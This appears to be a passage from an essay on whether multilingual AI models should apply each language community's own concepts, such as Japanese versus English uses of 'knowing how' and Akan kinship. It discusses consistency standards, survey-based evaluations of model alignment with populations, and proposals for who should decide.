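In a second story, a schoolboy named Ken sings out of tune. His father hires a surgeon to operate on Ken in his sleep and make him a good singer. Nobody tells Ken, and at a karaoke bar he sings perfectly, to his surprise. This time 79% of English speakers but only 17% of Japanese speakers said he knows how to sing well. The reversal rules out the simplest explanation, that Japanese participants were readier to say yes. About 100 people answered in each language for each story.

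Izumi, Tsugita and Mizumoto (2019), in *Knowing How in Japanese*, had argued from grammar that such sentences express a different modality (a kind of possibility or requirement) in Japanese and do not directly concern ability. They are roughly about how one should do the thing, which Tom has learned from his book, whereas Ken has the ability but no idea how he got it.

An earlier survey by the same circle of philosophers makes it unlikely that the Japanese participants simply believe a book can teach someone to ski. It asked which sentences sounded unnatural. In one, the speaker claimed to know how to swim from having read a book, while admitting to being unable to swim. About 63% of English speakers objected to it, compared with 16% of Japanese speakers for one Japanese version and 3% for another. Because the speaker admits to being unable to swim, beliefs about what books can teach can't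 explain the difference. When the sentence was about knowing how to spell "silhouette" without being able to spell it, around 80% objected in both languages, so the Japanese participants were not generally more tolerant of odd sentences.

The difference could matter in practice. Suppose a holiday camp has an English rule that the deep pool is open to any child who knows how to swim. If an assistant translates the rule into Japanese word for word, the translated rule may admit children who have only had a classroom lesson. A good translation would use a word like "can", as Japanese speakers ordinarily do for physical abilities.

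Mizumoto and colleagues also tested 2024 chatbots on cases of this kind and got conflicting judgments in English and Japanese. Those models are now several generations old. The conflict may not be a fault, because speakers of the two languages also disagree.

### Which steps hold

Some values depend on categories much more than others. A person needs very few categories to wish to avoid pain, but nobody can wish to support their *abusua* without having that category. The American and Chinese participants in the research on "immoral" and *bu daode* largely agreed about which acts are harmful. A model using another community's ontology could therefore protect people from injury quite well and still fail them on questions of inheritance, funerals or what children owe their parents.

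The claim that a model uses "its own categories" is also only partly true. Models have given the French word *cravate* meanings that belong to the English "tie", but GPT-4 distinguished the two Russian categories of blue. So a critic has to show for each concept that the model merges or replaces it.

Many differences between concepts have no consequences. Rane and colleagues note that one person may think of a sweet red apple and another of a tart green one, and the two can still talk about apples. They contrast this with a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian, which they attribute to the system lacking the concept of crossing a street away from a crosswalk. A difference matters when it changes which category the people involved belong to, as it does for a sister's son when an Akan man asks an assistant to warn his family.

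The weakest claim is that nobody corrects the mistake. People often repair misunderstandings in conversation, and Rane and colleagues want AI systems to do so too. A user who asks for a birthday message to an uncle will probably notice the wrong word for "uncle" and say so. But users can correct only the mistakes they see, and if an assistant sends flood warnings on its own, the man may have no chance to object until the water has risen. The argument therefore gets stronger as people let models act without checking each step.

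### The same judgment everywhere, or each language's own

Mizumoto and colleagues describe two standards for a multilingual model. Cross-linguistic consistency requires the same judgment in every language. Folk-consistency requires the judgment that speakers of each language would give. If $J(q,l)$ is the model's judgment of case $q$ in language $l$, and $H(q,l)$ is the usual judgment among speakers of $l$, the two standards are

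$$J(q,l)=J(q,l')\ \text{ for all } l,l'\qquad\text{and}\qquad J(q,l)=H(q,l)\ \text{ for all } l$$

A model can meet both standards only if $H(q,l)$ is the same in every language. For Tom, $H(q,l)$ is "yes" in Japanese and "no" in English, so no model can meet both.

Cross-linguistic consistency matters to a bilingual family. If they ask about Tom in both languages and get opposite answers, they will reasonably wonder whether to trust either. A company with staff in Osaka and Leeds needs its safety rules to admit the same people in both places. On questions with a checkable answer, a model that gives conflicting answers in two languages is wrong in at least one of them. But consistency doesn't determine which judgment the model should give. If developers choose the English one, Japanese speakers have to accept English usage as the authority on a Japanese verb.

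Folk-consistency starts from the idea that words mean what their speakers use them to mean. Most Japanese speakers would consider a Japanese sentence denying that Tom knows how to ski false. The opposite answers in the two languages can also both be true if the Japanese sentence is about method and the English one is about ability.

Folk-consistency seems the better standard for the meanings of words, provided the model explains the difference to anyone who runs into it. The model could also avoid the disputed verb by writing that Tom has learned the method but has never skied, which is true in both languages. Extending folk-consistency to moral verdicts would need a separate defence. If most speakers of a language despised some minority, a folk-consistent model would have to judge that minority the same way, and the examples of Tom and Ken don't support that.

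Making a model more consistent across languages can make it lose local knowledge. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) used four methods to bring languages closer together in a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters. It tested the model in six languages on general knowledge, where answers should not vary by language, and on local questions with the country's name removed. The language of a question such as "What is the emergency number?" was then the only clue to the country.

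All four methods improved the model's general knowledge on average and worsened its local answers. The method that hurt local answers most taught the model to prefer answers in the question's own language, to carry over its abilities from English. It gained 1.9 points on general knowledge and lost 3.4 on local questions. Han and colleagues then adjusted the hidden states directly, in the middle layers for general knowledge and in deeper layers for local knowledge. This improved both scores, though some of the trade-off remained.

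An emergency number is a fact, not a concept, so the experiment measures the harm from consistency only indirectly. It also shows that language can be a crude clue to where a user lives. Han and colleagues scored Spanish answers against life in Spain, so a model that did well on their test could give a Spanish speaker in Mexico the wrong number.

### What current models do

Models don't fully meet either standard. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, gave eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, up to 105 short moral stories in six languages and collected 1.1 million replies. They asked whether the act in each story was wrong and, separately, whether it was right, then averaged how often a model judged the act wrong under each question. If a model calls an act wrong in 70% of its replies to "Was it wrong?" and in 90% of its replies to "Was it right?",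 its score for the act is 80%. Half the difference, 10 points, measures its tendency to answer "no".

The same model's scores in two languages correlated at 0.88 on average, compared with 0.81 for two different models in the same language. So the moral judgments depended more on the model than on the language. This is closer to cross-linguistic consistency than to folk-consistency. However, the figures don't compare the models with speakers of the six languages, who may also agree about many of the stories.

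Huang and colleagues also found that yes-or-no answers can mislead researchers who test models across languages. A Japanese speaker who answers *hai* ("yes") to a neutral negative question such as "Do you not agree?" means that they do not agree. When the team asked models negative questions, a fixed rule for interpreting the opening "yes" or "no" conflicted with the rest of the reply in 31.3% of cases, compared with 3.3% for ordinary questions. A researcher who counts every *hai* as an English "yes" would therefore impose English categories on the data when testing whether the model uses them. The question about Tom is an ordinary one, so it is largely unaffected.

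A model whose answers vary between languages may still not reflect the views of the people who speak them. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked GPT-4o mini, an older model, moral questions from two international surveys in the languages people had originally answered them in. Its answers differed between languages, but they placed countries outside the rich West closer to Western ones than the surveys do. On bribery and fare-dodging, the model condemned nearly everything in every language, and more severely than people do. On political violence, its answers varied more between countries than people's answers did.

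*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) likewise reports that models' moral judgments differ between languages but do not match those of the community that supplied the reference answers. Labat and colleagues (2026) tested more than thirty models and found that the answers of all the consistent, instruction-tuned ones varied by language, but only on certain questions.

### Objections

A language can express a concept it has no single word for. English speakers can say "father's elder brother", and the story of Tom and Ken can be told in English. A model built mainly on English could therefore, in principle, express any community's distinctions, but only once they come up. Someone who writes "my uncle" in English has no reason to specify which side of the family he is on unless they already expect the model to get it wrong. Members of the majority don't have to add such details, because the model's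 first guess suits them.

Donald Davidson raised a more philosophical objection in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). He argued against the idea that different peoples organise experience in ways that have nothing in common. If two groups' conceptual schemes differed that much, he argued, neither could translate the other's language. But to recognise that someone is speaking at all, we have to credit them with detailed beliefs and intentions, and we can hardly do that without translating their words. If translation failed completely, we would therefore have no good reason to think we had met a language.

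Imagining a chain of languages doesn't help. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian ourselves. We would know this only because a Saturnian seemed to tell us so, and we would then have to wonder whether we had understood the Saturnian. Davidson also noticed that the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf explained Hopi ideas in English, even though he thought the two languages could not be matched to each other.

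If Davidson is right, no community has an ontology that developers could never come to understand. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that nobody could be in a position to judge that other people's concepts were radically different from their own. But the misrepresentation argument requires only modest differences, and Davidson accepts those. He grants that something easy to express in one language may be hard to express in another, and that such contrasts can be explained within a single language. This makes the problem more tractable, since a model could explain the two ways of knowing how to ski to anyone who asked, but it might still apply the wrong one when nobody asks.

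His test is also too coarse for many of the relevant cases because it compares languages. Two Americans can disagree about whether an aunt is immediate family and still have no difficulty translating each other's words.

Developers might reply that their model has the right concepts but uses the wrong one by default. Good evidence supports this in some cases, including the steering experiments that brought out unused cultural detail. The man whose nephew got no flood warning is no better off, but his case is easier to fix if the model already has the right concept, because changing a default takes far less work than building a new model. If a community appears in very little text, the model may lack the concept altogether, and changing the default wouldn't help.

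A poor default may also do harm that no single user notices. Haghighi and colleagues define "ontological harm" as the long-term effect of systems that limit what people can think, discuss or regard as possible. In a therapy app, a critic concerned with values would look for groups that are ignored or censored, while one concerned with ontology would also ask whether the app allows for healing as something a community does together. This harm is plausible if millions of people consult the same few models, but Haghighi and colleagues don't measure it in users, and there is still little evidence that models narrow people's concepts.

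The last objection is that common concepts benefit people by making it easier for strangers to cooperate and for institutions to treat everyone alike. Uneven treatment is a real problem. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's accuracy in judging values differed by 26 points between its best and worst languages. Giving models a detailed scoring guide generally narrowed such gaps, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 16.3 to 10.6 points.

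The guide helped because it made the standard explicit, which a hidden majority concept doesn't do. A court that divides every estate among the children formally treats everyone alike, but an Akan family that traces inheritance through the mother might not consider that fair. When people from different communities have to share one rule, it is usually fairest to state whom it covers.

### Differences within a country

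The community a model serves is harder to identify than the argument so far implies. In Tom's case, 32% of the Japanese speakers who answered sided with the English majority, so a model that always applied "the Japanese concept" of knowing how would misread about a third of them.

Survey researchers have long disagreed about how much countries matter. Some argue that values vary far more within countries than between them, while others defend nations as powerful cultural units. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, brought this dispute to language models in August 2026. They compared ten models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey in 29 European countries and Israel, using questions on trust, politics, climate, sexuality and basic values. They put each question to each model 20 times in English and took its most common answer. For a question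 with $R$ options, the agreement between person $p$ and model $m$ is

$$A=1-\frac{|a_p-a_m|}{R}$$

where $a_p$ and $a_m$ are their answers. The team averaged this score over the questions.

Swedes agreed with the models most and Bulgarians least, with a gap of 0.09, or about one step on an eleven-point scale. Differences between social groups were smaller. Agreement was up to 0.039 higher among people who found it easy to live on their household's income than among those who struggled, and up to 0.051 higher among Protestants than among Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. It was also higher among people with more education. Some of the religious gap may come from questions about same-sex couples, on which most of the models either supported equal rights or refused to answer.

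Bulgaria and Sweden also differ in income and education, which might explain the gap between them. Wightman and colleagues tested this by reweighting the respondents so that every country had roughly the same social mix. The differences between countries hardly shrank, so social mix does not account for most of them. Depending on the model, country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in people's scores, and the 15 social variables together explained a similar amount. Combining country and the social variables raised the figure to between 28% and 43%, which still leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

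How much country matters also depends on the questions. Country explained much less for most models on the 21 items about Schwartz's basic values than on the full list, which also covered political subjects. A developer who wants to represent people's basic values may do better to start from religion or income than from nationality.

High agreement in this study may not mean that a model understands people. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large had the highest average scores, and both tended to choose the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer. The survey also can't show whether Swedes and Bulgarians understand its questions the same way. Wightman and colleagues cite evidence that answers to its short values questionnaire are fairly comparable across countries, but that value scores from the World Values Survey are poorly comparable outside rich democracies.

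A national average can reward a model for ignoring a minority. Suppose 80% of a country answer 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and 20% answer 2. A model that answers 8 agrees perfectly with the majority and scores $1-6/11=0.45$ with the minority. Its national score is

$$0.8\times1+0.2\times0.45=0.89$$

A compromise answer of 7 would raise the minority's score to 0.55 but lower the national score to 0.84. A developer tuning the model for the national score would therefore choose the majority's answer and report good alignment with the country.

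Tuning a model to a national profile can also turn a common view into a stereotype, as when most of a model's "Indian" metaphors for death became the same broken clay pot. Finer categories help only up to a point. Wightman and colleagues warn that social categories are researchers' inventions, and that people with a minority view may share something that no survey records. In Ghana, "Akan" is a better guide to family than "Ghanaian", but an assistant still can't infer from it whether a particular man organises his life around his clan or around his wife and children.

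### Who should decide

Someone chooses which concepts a model applies, even if only by keeping the default. According to *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), a small central group usually sets one standard of a good response for everyone. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) objects that training on average preferences obscures legitimate differences between groups, though it accepts that developers could combine feedback in ways that preserve disagreement.

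Public deliberation could give a uniform standard more authority. *Positive Alignment* (2026) discusses it as a way to make a model's written principles more than the judgment of a few engineers. The paper also favours standards that fit the model's role, such as the ethics of teaching for a tutor and impartiality for a mediator. People can read and contest such principles. But a public assembly could agree unanimously that a model should "protect families" while its members had different ideas of what a family is, and they would discover the disagreement only when the model acted.

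Users could choose which norms a model follows. *CommunityBench* (2026) describes work that lets them do this, and other methods put a person's stated preferences into the prompt. This respects the Akan man who wants his own children warned first, whatever his clan expects. It works less well for someone who doesn't realise there is a choice, or whose concept isn't among the options. Yao and colleagues add that full personalisation needs a lot of data about each user and can do little for new users.

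Letting communities decide would leave the decision to people who know the concepts firsthand, as Akan speakers know what *abusua* means better than a developer in California does. But someone has to speak for the community, and a procedure for representing it can easily favour its majority, as the 50% threshold in the Sri Lankan survey did. Authority over a word's meaning also doesn't confer authority over the people who use it, so a lineage head who can explain who belongs to the *abusua* doesn't thereby gain the right to decide whom a member's phone should warn.

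Yao and colleagues propose a more limited role for community information, as a starting guess when a model knows little about the user. The model would revise that guess as it learned more, and the guess should not override values the user has expressed. This seems the most sensible use of group data, because a wrong guess does less damage when the user can easily correct it.

Another proposal is to keep several models. "Pluralistic alignment" is the general aim of making models that can represent many values and perspectives, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts both cultural steering and personalisation as forms of it. In one design, Modular Pluralism, a general model draws on small models that each represent a community. Developers can add a community without retraining the general model.

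*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) points out that combining such models to reflect a whole population assumes that each one represents its own group well, an assumption that is hard to test. The design also doesn't specify which small model should answer a short message in English from Accra.

For some requests, an assistant can act well without settling whose concept is right. Let $p$ be the chance that the user would count a certain relative as family, $L$ the loss if that relative needed a flood warning and got none, and $c$ the cost of an unnecessary message. The assistant should send the warning whenever

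$$pL>c$$

If the harm a warning could prevent is a thousand times the burden of giving it, an assistant should warn anyone with more than a one in a thousand chance of counting. That easily includes both the man's children and his sister's. Including everyone who might count is not a safe way to divide an estate, because whatever goes to a nephew reduces a child's share. An assistant drafting the man's will should therefore ask him whom he means.
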